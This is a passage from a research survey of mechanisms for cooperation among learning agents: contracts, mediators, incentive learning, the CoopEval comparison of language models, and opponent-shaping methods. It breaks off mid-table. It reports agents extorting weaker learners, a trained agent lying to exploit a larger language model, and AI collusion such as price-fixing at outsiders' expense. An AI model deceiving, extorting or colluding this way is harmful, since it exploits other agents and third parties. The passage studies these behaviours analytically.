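1. One agent proposes a contract, which states how much reward will move between agents for each state and joint action. The transfers always add up to zero. The contract can also include a payment on signing.
2. Every agent accepts or rejects it, and a single rejection cancels it.
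3. The game begins. If everyone has accepted, the transfers change the agents' rewards for the rest of the episode, but the agents can still take any action they like.

In Clean Up, an agent might offer another agent some of its reward for each piece of waste the other removes. The offer benefits the first agent if the extra apples are worth more than the reward it gives away. The other agent accepts because without a contract nobody cleans and no apples grow.

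Because the others can't go ahead without a member that refuses, staying out no longer pays, as it could under voluntary reward exchange.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. In these equilibria, no agent could gain by changing its own policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats. The other agents will accept a contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. The proposer keeps whatever is left, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. It can secure that total with a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint policy more than the agent could gain by departing.

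The same reasoning shows why the result can be very unfair. Without a contract, each member of the common fund ends with 1 unit. A proposer can offer the fine described above and ask each of the others for a signing payment of 1. This leaves them no worse off than having no contract, so in equilibrium they accept, and the proposer ends with 5 units while the others have 1 each. If each member needs 1.75 units, three of the four fall short even though the total is the maximum of 8. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the transfers, which may reduce the total.

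The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. Every agent must see the full state of the game. Either the contract must depend on what each agent did, or the next state must reveal who deviated. Only one agent can make proposals. If two can, one of them may steer the game towards a state where it can demand more when the other makes an offer.

Willis and colleagues object that contracts of this kind have to specify a transfer for every joint action in every state. Seven agents with eight actions each have about two million joint actions per state. Practical contracts therefore have to be much simpler than those in the theorem.

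### Learning to write and sign them

Agents that learn to negotiate and play at the same time can settle on a bad contract. Early in training, they have not yet learned how to respond to a good one, so it looks no better than the others. Christoffersen and colleagues' method, MOCA, separates the two tasks. It first draws contracts at random and trains the agents to play under each. It then freezes this behaviour and trains the agents only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

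The researchers tested it with groups of two, four and eight agents. They designed the contracts by hand and let the agents choose only one number in each. In Cleanup, this was the payment, up to 0.2, that an agent received from the others for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for taking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance that lost 100 points per step of delay could pay the cars ahead, which lost only 1, to let it through.

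In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents reached the best possible total at every group size. In the three longer games, groups trained with MOCA almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions, and often much better. The controller has to search a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with group size. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was enough space to avoid conflict and selfish agents did best without a contract. In a public goods game much like the common fund, ordinary training on the game with contracts did better than MOCA, especially in larger groups.

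These results show that a well-chosen contract can work, but the designers had already identified the behaviour to reward or fine. The agents also received simplified observations, such as the position of the nearest apple, and had no beams. During negotiation training, the method checked the consent of only two other agents at a time, which is easier to get than unanimous agreement among eight.

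The theorem's contracts also leave the other agents no better off for signing, so a small error in an agent's estimates could make it refuse. Once a contract is in force, errors can lead agents to deviate from it. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies a principal that offers to pay agents for their behaviour, discourages such deviations with small extra payments. Its experiments achieved high group welfare in sequential social dilemmas with little change to the agents' rewards.

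### Delegating the choice

A group that can't transfer rewards may be able to use a mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that chooses to delegate to it. The agents know the mediator's rule in advance. In the common fund, the mediator could contribute everyone's unit if all four members delegate, and otherwise let those who delegated keep theirs.

If the other three delegate, a member gets 2 by joining them and 1 by keeping its own unit, because the mediator then keeps the others' units for them too. If someone else has stayed out, the mediator keeps a delegating member's unit for it, as the member would have done on its own. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone. But a single member that stays out by mistake reduces the total from 8 to 4.

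McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) object in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* that punishing agents that don't delegate tends to hurt everyone. Their mediator tries to improve outcomes for the agents that delegate without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased welfare in their experiments, and when its model of the agents' preferences was wrong, results fell only to the level without the mediator. In the common fund, however, not punishing members that stay out encourages free-riding. If three members delegate, the mediator can raise their payoffs from 1 to 1.5 each by contributing their units. The fourth then gets 2.5 by staying out but only 2 by joining.

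In longer games, the mediator has to learn what to do. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is a separate agent that trains alongside the others. Every k steps, each agent decides whether to commit to the mediator for the next k steps. The mediator's reward is the sum of the committed agents' rewards. It can also have information that the agents lack, which gives them another reason to commit.

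### Choosing a fair leader

A mediator can also influence a group without acting for anyone. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) study games in which one agent leads at each step and the others respond. Leading is an advantage, and their mediator controls only who leads.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2. If one agent leads and defects for four steps, it gets 12 in total and the other gets −8. If the two agents take turns leading instead, each gets 2 when the leader always defects and 6 when the leader always cooperates.

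The mediator encourages cooperation in three ways. It chooses leaders to maximise the lowest expected return in the group. It records past rewards, so it can give a fair leader another turn. This incentive disappears at the last step, when no later turns remain, so the mediator can also transfer reward between agents at the end of the game. When Dodwadmath and Maghsudi removed these transfers, agents learned to behave fairly until the last step and then defected.

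With all three parts, groups of two and four agents reached the fairest possible outcome in a version of Chicken and came close to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did better than groups with a fixed leader, alternating leaders or leaders chosen by vote. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also prove that agents converge to optimally fair policies when they know the full game, when leading is always an advantage and when each agent has a single best way to be chosen again. But the followers in these games make the best immediate response, so they can't resist an unfair leader. The agents also have to trust the mediator with information about their rewards.

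### Rewards from one agent to another

Agents can also use gifting, in which one agent gives another some of its reward at any step, without a mediator or a prior agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this can't change the Nash equilibria of a game, because nothing binds the giver. Members of the common fund might promise to pay anyone who contributes, but once someone has contributed, each member does better by keeping its money. In the researchers' experiments, agents that could give gifts still settled on poor outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup.

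*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) has agents learn what a reward will achieve. Each agent has an incentive function, which takes what the agent sees and what the others do, and produces a reward for each of them. Training works in a loop:

1. The agents act and reward one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using both the game's rewards and those from other agents.
3. Each giver works out how its rewards changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own reward from the game. It then adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward.

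In its ideal form, the LIO method requires each agent to know how the others learn, including their network parameters. Otherwise the agent has to estimate these parameters from the others' behaviour.

Learned or fixed incentives can stop working when the game's rewards change. If every payoff in the common fund doubles, the dilemma stays the same, but keeping a unit saves a member 1 instead of 0.5, so a fine of 0.6 is now too small to deter it.

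Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* by basing incentives on differences between agents' rewards. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

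Suppose a defector gets 0 and the cooperator it exploits has been getting −3. The defector sends 0 and receives a reply of −3. This swaps their rewards, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so the defector no longer gains by exploiting its partner. Doubling all rewards or adding the same amount to each doesn't change this result.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the coin-collecting game with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs of each. When rewards were constant, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value did about as well as DRIVE in the coin and harvesting games. When rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, cooperation with fixed tokens usually deteriorated, sometimes below the level of agents with no incentives. LIO still worked despite these changes in the four-agent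 coin game, but not in the others. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when rewards were close to zero.

DRIVE depends on honest replies, and an agent that reports a false difference can penalise others unfairly. The theory also assumes the agents are alike. If one earns more only because of a better position, its neighbours' replies penalise it as if it had exploited them.

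### A planner for a shared resource

A central planner can encourage cooperation through the way it divides what the group produces. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates networks of 50 individuals, each with a resource pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools. The pools then grow, and the planner decides how to divide each one among its members. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and anyone whose resources fall below a minimum can no longer cooperate.

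Two familiar rules failed. When the planner divided each pool equally, contributing was no longer worthwhile for individual members, and cooperation and resources fell to almost nothing. When it divided the pool in proportion to members' contributions, about half the population cooperated. The others remained without enough resources to contribute, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65.

Qin and colleagues then trained a neural-network planner to divide the pools, with the population's average resources as its reward. In networks with a few highly connected individuals, nearly everyone cooperated by the end of a 200-step test, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. All eight training runs without guidance failed, with an average of 5% of individuals cooperating, but seven of eight succeeded when the planner began by imitating simple rules, including one that combined equal and proportional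 shares.

The trained planner was also less reliable on new networks. In tests lasting 20,000 steps, cooperation eventually declined in two of the four types of network. A simpler rule that the researchers derived from the planner's behaviour worked well in all four. It mixes equal shares, proportional shares and payments to the pool's owner, depending on how rich the group is and how many neighbours the owner has. In some conditions, it lets owners with few neighbours keep more, which protects them from becoming too poor to contribute. When resources are plentiful, it shares the pools of well-connected owners more equally.

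The simulated individuals follow a fixed rule for copying their neighbours, so people, with whom other researchers have tested planners, may respond differently.

### Comparing four mechanisms

These experiments use different games and agents, so they don't show which approach works best. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms using the same language models and games:

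- Repetition: the same players meet again and can respond to what their partner did before.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's past behaviour. One version, Reputation−, shows only the partner's own recent games. The other, Reputation+, also shows the records of its former partners, their former partners, and so on.
- Mediation: players can delegate their choice.
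- Contracting: players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracting, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted to choose one. A contract took effect only if every player then accepted it.

The six models, all older than those in *OpenSocialJax*, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points, and together they made over 50,000 decisions in four games. Two of the games were a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the proceeds. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers set prices from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

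Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If an outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can achieve the same payoffs with mediation or contracting, and also with repetition or Reputation+ if further rounds are likely enough. For Reputation−, they prove this only for Nash equilibrium. Unlike Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't rule out bad outcomes, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject every contract and defect.

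In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
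| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. Contracting did best, partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others did. Mediation came second because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest.

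Scores under contracting differed greatly between models, despite the high average. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, probably because contracts transferred reward to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.557. In the public goods game it earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although this figure varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

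### Why reputation did so badly

The theory doesn't explain reputation's low scores. Reputation+ has a stronger guarantee than the other version of reputation but scored lower. The models also saw only the last three rounds, and with that limit, repetition and both versions of reputation have the same guarantee.

The models' behaviour explains this better. Under reputation, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in their reasoning for 58% of decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing them fewer past rounds tended to increase cooperation.

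A defection on someone's record can mean they exploited a partner or punished a cheat. Reputation+ provides the information to tell these apart, but the models seem to have had trouble interpreting it. Tewolde suggests that the models also needed a way to agree on a norm for judging records. The experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a simpler rating system might work much better.

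### What selection adds

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. All six models started with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grew if it earned more than average and shrank if it earned less. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection favoured models that cooperated with one another, and average earnings rose to almost 1. The researchers could not test reputation this way because a player's results under reputation depend on its partners' earlier games with others.

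This answers part of the worry that competition will eliminate cooperative agents. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were, using payoffs from games they had already played. No model learned anything new, and nobody trained one to find weaknesses in the contracts or mediators. Much of the improvement probably occurred because models that had handled the mechanisms badly became less common.

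### Verifying and enforcing an agreement

All these experiments assume that agreements are enforced automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break a contract, because the software changes their rewards. In practice, someone has to observe what each agent did and enforce the agreement.

If a monitor in the common fund catches only one free-rider in four, the fine has to exceed 2 for the expected fine to outweigh the 0.5 that a free-rider saves. If the monitor also wrongly fines 5% of contributors, the fine has to exceed 2.5. But if nobody contributes, each member has only the 1 unit it kept, so it can't pay a fine that large. Monitoring also uses up some of the gains from cooperation.

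It is harder for a platform to check whether an agent put effort into a shared task, or whether it took the last apple because it was greedy or because it couldn't see the others, than to record whether it made a payment or delivered a file. Some things can't be transferred at all. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which may be worth little to the person who receives it.

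Repetition needs no payments or third party, only partners who are likely to meet again and can see what the other did. It scored almost as high as contracting after selection, which makes it attractive where enforcement is weak. But it isn't available in a market where agents constantly meet strangers.

### Cooperation at others' expense

Agents that cooperate with each other may harm people outside the group. In the Traveler's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, for example, two sellers that both charge the highest price receive the full cooperative score of 1. The customers who pay that price are not players in the game and don't affect the score. A contract that stops the sellers from undercutting each other would be a price-fixing agreement.

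The same can happen in the common fund. Suppose outsiders lose 1.5 units for each unit contributed, for example through pollution. With full contribution, the members together still gain 4 units compared with no contribution, but outsiders lose 6. All four members would sign the contract, and better enforcement would only make the harm to outsiders more certain.

Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion, and Tewolde argues that evaluations should examine who benefits and who bears the costs. One remedy is to make outsiders parties to the agreement. If those harmed by the fund could reject the contract, the members would have to offer them at least 6 units to accept it. The members stand to gain only 4, so they would leave the fund empty. But customers, neighbours and future users are often too numerous or too hard to identify to take part, and a mechanism that requires everyone's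 consent might then never produce an agreement.

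## Training agents to respond to one another's learning

Agents that keep meeting the same partner can enforce cooperation themselves, without the outside enforcer that contracts, fines and mediators need. The simplest way is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous move. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with enough rounds to come, even a selfish agent does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating.

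Selfish agents can therefore cooperate without built-in altruism or an outside authority, but they have to learn to reciprocate. Always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and independent learners usually converge to it.

### Detecting a defection and answering it

In a payoff table, anyone can see whether a partner defected. In a longer game, the same action may be harmless or greedy depending on what follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore measured defection by how much the partner gains from it. Their agent first learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. When both players receive the sum of the two rewards, they learn a cooperative policy, and when each receives only its own, they learn a selfish one. In a real game, the agent switches between the two:

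1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. When the partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, both with the partner's actual action and with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from that step.
3. The agent adds up these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
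4. It then goes back to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, an agent's partner gains 1 by defecting once while the agent cooperates. If both then defect for a round instead of cooperating, the partner loses 2, so one round of punishment is enough to outweigh the gain.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in the coin-collecting game Coins.

| Agent | Return with a copy of itself | Return against a selfish agent, compared with being selfish too | What its partner gains by cooperating rather than being selfish |
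|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switching | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the switching agent made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. A stricter agent, which turned permanently selfish if its partner departed at all from the agent's own cooperative policy, did no better than the selfish one because it treated harmless differences as defection. The pattern was the same in a version of Pong where scoring gave a player a reward of 1 and the other player a penalty of 2, so the players did best jointly when nobody scored.

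The researchers also trained new selfish learners in Coins against each type of agent. They learned to exploit the cooperative agent but to cooperate with the switching agent, and both players then earned more than two selfish agents would have.

The designer builds reciprocity into this agent by deciding what counts as cooperation and writing the rule for switching. Reciprocity would be more convincing if selfish agents discovered it through learning.

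### Why ordinary learners stop cooperating

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability p if its partner has just cooperated and with probability q if it has just defected. To keep things simple, the partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The first player then cooperates in a share x = q + (p − q)y of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

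first player: 1 − x + 3y

partner: 1 − y + 3x

Suppose p, q and y all start at 0.5. An ordinary learner treats the other's policy as fixed. With y fixed, the first player only loses by cooperating, so it lowers both p and q. The partner lowers y too, because its cooperation makes no difference to how the first player behaves. Both drift towards always defecting.

The partner would gain from cooperating if p exceeded q by more than 1/3, because each extra unit of cooperation would reduce its payoff by 1 but return 3(p − q). The altruism weight that secures cooperation in this game is also 1/3, so a responsive partner can replace an altruistic preference. But an ordinary learner never deliberately makes p higher than q, because it ignores its effect on what its partner learns.

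### Learning with the partner's next step in view

Opponent shaping adds this effect. (The "opponent" may be a potential partner.) Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the approach with a method called LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, an ordinary learner increases its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead increases

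V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step the partner is about to take to raise its own return, and η is the size of that step. The symbol ∇₂ means the rate of change with respect to the partner's parameters. For small steps, the agent moves its parameters in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies how much a change in the partner's policy would benefit the agent by how much the agent can steer the partner's learning toward that change.

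In the example, a small rise in p makes cooperating more rewarding for the partner by three times the size of the rise, and an equal rise in q makes it less rewarding by the same amount. Any increase in the partner's cooperation raises the first player's payoff by three times that increase. With η = 0.1, the shaping term is therefore 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 for p and −0.9 for q.

| | Ordinary term | Shaping term | Total |
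|---|---|---|---|
| p (cooperate after cooperation) | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| q (cooperate after defection) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The first player now cooperates more after cooperation and less after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If it multiplies each total by 0.1 and updates twice, p reaches about 0.58 and q falls to about 0.22. The gap between p and q is then above 1/3, and the partner's learning starts to raise y.

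Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA agents −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. In the Coin Game, a version of Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour.

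LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, in which each agent proceeds on the assumption that the other will comply. It restores a term that LOLA had dropped, to make learning more stable.

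### Making it cheaper

The shaping term in LOLA depends on how each parameter of one network affects the learning of each parameter in the other, which means a trillion pairs for two networks with a million parameters each. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) avoids these calculations. It builds on *LOQA* (2024), which assumes that a partner chooses actions more often when it expects a higher return from them. An agent can then influence its partner by changing which actions bring the partner higher returns, without simulating how the partner's network will learn.

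Their method changes only the advantage in the policy-gradient update. At step t, agent 1 uses

A₁(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier steps) × A₂(t)

where β sets the strength of shaping and A₂ is the partner's advantage. If the game has been going well for agent 1, it favours actions that help its partner. If it has been going badly, it favours actions that hurt its partner.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and training makes this favour more common. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.5, and training makes it less common.

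Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and LOQA implicitly multiply advantages in a way similar to Advantage Alignment. Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a bargaining game, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other but kept cooperating with selfish agents that exploited them, while Advantage Alignment agents stopped cooperating with such agents. The method also worked in the seven-player Commons Harvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, and the best alternative scored 0.94.

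They also prove that the extra term disappears at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good outcomes stable, but always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move agents away from it once they have settled there.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy. Five companies decided how much to spend on preventing climate damage, and three investors chose which companies to fund. To turn the simulation into a social dilemma, the researchers had to make this spending 70 times more effective than in the original. The Advantage Alignment agents then ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those given extra reward for green investment. They also reached the same final climate risk with less spending on prevention, and capital was spread more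 evenly among the companies.

Part of this success may come from something like altruism. Early in training, an agent's estimates lag behind its improving policy, so its past advantages tend to be positive because its results are better than it estimated. The extra term then acts like a weight on the other agents' rewards, and it fades as the estimates catch up. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues think this early bias helps agents avoid settling on defection. The agents need to know one another's advantages during training, which independent owners might not want to reveal.

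The positive results for Advantage Alignment come mostly from one group of researchers. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them in a tournament. They could not reproduce Advantage Alignment or LOQA, so they left both out.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

A shaper doesn't have to reciprocate fully. If the first player in the worked example sets p to 0.4 and q to 0, its partner gives up 1 by cooperating and gets 1.2 back, so the partner learns to cooperate every time. This strategy, called extortion, gives the partner 1.2 per round, slightly more than the 1 it would get by always defecting, and gives the first player 3.6.

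When two extortionists meet, each makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this can happen without any special shaping method. Their agents used sequence models, networks that read the whole history of an episode, and played 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent met another learner in half of the episodes and a simple player with random fixed probabilities of cooperating after each outcome in the rest. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

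Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under either of two learning algorithms. They defected instead if the simple players were removed, or if they were told who their partner was and so no longer had to work it out from its behaviour.

The researchers then tested their explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to recognise each partner's strategy and adapt to it within the episode, without any change to its network.
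2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two such extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the episode, and training reinforced the change.

The simple players matter because they force agents to stay adaptable, and adaptable agents can be extorted. The evidence for the last stage is stronger for a new method that predicts how the game will continue than for A2C, a standard algorithm. Agents using the new method moved steadily to cooperation. Agents using A2C cooperated at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. A2C had also produced a harsher extortionist, which earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation would have given it. The new method's extortionist earned about 0.9.

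These results all come from one two-player game with small networks. Language models also adapt to what they read, so the result may apply to them too, but Weis and colleagues did not test any.

### Language models that shape and reciprocate

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models, both two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, trained with their method ShapeLLM, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected its partner in the next. The table gives average rewards per round.

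| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper's reward changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the Stag Hunt, where both players want the same outcome but each fears the other won't cooperate, the shaper led its partner to the best result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. The partner ended with 0.10, although it could have secured at least 1 by defecting, so this went beyond the extortion described above. Shaping produced cooperation in that game only after the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation. Because this changed the shaper's preferences, the result doesn't show that a selfish shaper would choose to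 cooperate.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, aimed to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. They then adapted Advantage Alignment to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Agents also played against older versions of themselves to give them more varied partners.

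In Trust-and-Split, the most complex of the games, two players divide coins. In each round, a private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines whether a coin is worth 10 or 1 to a player. Each player sends one message before proposing a split, so they can coordinate by telling the truth or gain by lying. The best joint strategy is to give all the coins to whoever values them more.

| Training | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
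|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the gains from full cooperation but were much better protected against exploitation. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. But a selfish agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

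Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Without the shaping term, every run ended in greedy play, even when agents still played against their older versions.

### Exploiting weaker learners

LOLA, ShapeLLM and the extortionist agents that Weis and colleagues trained all earned more than the less sophisticated learners they played against. Advantage Alignment agents are less exploitative, but they also take advantage of agents that always cooperate. In a simpler version of the coin-splitting game, they scored 134 against such agents, while the cooperators scored 103.

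With Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, one agent can do both. They trained a network to produce an update rule that maximises an agent's return over its lifetime, rather than designing the rule themselves. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its own games. By the end of 50 matches of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against DUOS, an ordinary learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS changed during the matches. Two copies of DUOS, however, cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds over their lifetime.

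However, whenever DUOS played against itself in training, both copies received credit for their average return, so it learned to cooperate with its copies from a full team reward. It learned to exploit ordinary learners from its own reward.

Equally capable shapers may thus cooperate with one another while agents with weaker learning methods get lower rewards as a result. The owners of those agents would then have a reason to upgrade, as Foerster and colleagues found for LOLA, but those who can't afford to would remain vulnerable.

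### Larger groups

Most of these experiments had two players, and reciprocity is harder in a group. In the four-member common fund, a contribution costs a member 0.5. If one other member responds by contributing in the next round, the first gets back 0.5 and only breaks even. At least two of the other three have to respond for the first to gain. With eight members, a contribution costs 0.75 and each response returns 0.25, so at least four of the other seven have to respond.

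Withholding contributions also punishes members indiscriminately. A member that keeps its unit to punish a free-rider takes just as much from those who contributed, so it can't use that unit to reward one member while punishing another. Fines on a single member avoid this problem, but they bring back the costs of enforcement.

The seven-player harvest and the investment simulation show that Advantage Alignment can help in groups. In the investment simulation, however, all the companies shared one policy and all the investors shared another, which makes coordination easier than it would be among agents with different owners.

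### Who gets what

Even between two players, reciprocity doesn't determine how to divide the gains. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, and some are very unequal. In the extortion example, the partner always cooperates and gets 1.2 per round, while the extortionist gets 3.6. If the partner needs 1.75, then 1.2 is too little, although mutual cooperation would give it 3.

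These methods also protect only members that can withhold something from the others. An agent that cleans the river in Clean Up can stop cleaning if the others treat it badly. But selfish shapers have no reason to look after an agent that is stuck in a far corner and can't affect their rewards, however badly it needs apples.

To make reciprocity fairer, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training the cooperative policy on an inequity-averse objective instead of the sum of rewards, and keeping the rest of their method unchanged. The agent would then punish departures from a fair division. But if two agents' owners choose different objectives, each agent may treat the other's cooperation as defection.

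## Whether more cooperation leaves the group better off

Researchers who change the rules, or who let agents punish one another, usually count a rise in cooperation as success. Others ask what was lost to achieve it. This question comes mostly from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when members of a population copy whoever is doing well. In *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's proposed mechanisms for increasing cooperation. They concluded that hidden costs to individuals and institutions can make maximum cooperation harmful to the group, and that welfare should be the main objective.

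### Net welfare

Net welfare is what the members earn from the game minus everything used up on incentives, monitoring and punishment. A fine that goes to other members only moves reward around, so net welfare doesn't change. A fine that nobody receives reduces net welfare, and so does any reward the punisher gives up to impose a fine. Money from an outside institution also counts as a cost, since otherwise any subsidy would appear to be free.

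When everyone contributes fully to the common fund, each member gains 1 unit, so enforcement that uses up more than 1 unit per member leaves the group poorer than if nobody had contributed.

Enforcement can also be worthwhile up to a point and wasteful beyond it. The costs in this table are invented.

| Scheme | Members contributing | Total from the fund | Cost | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
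| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
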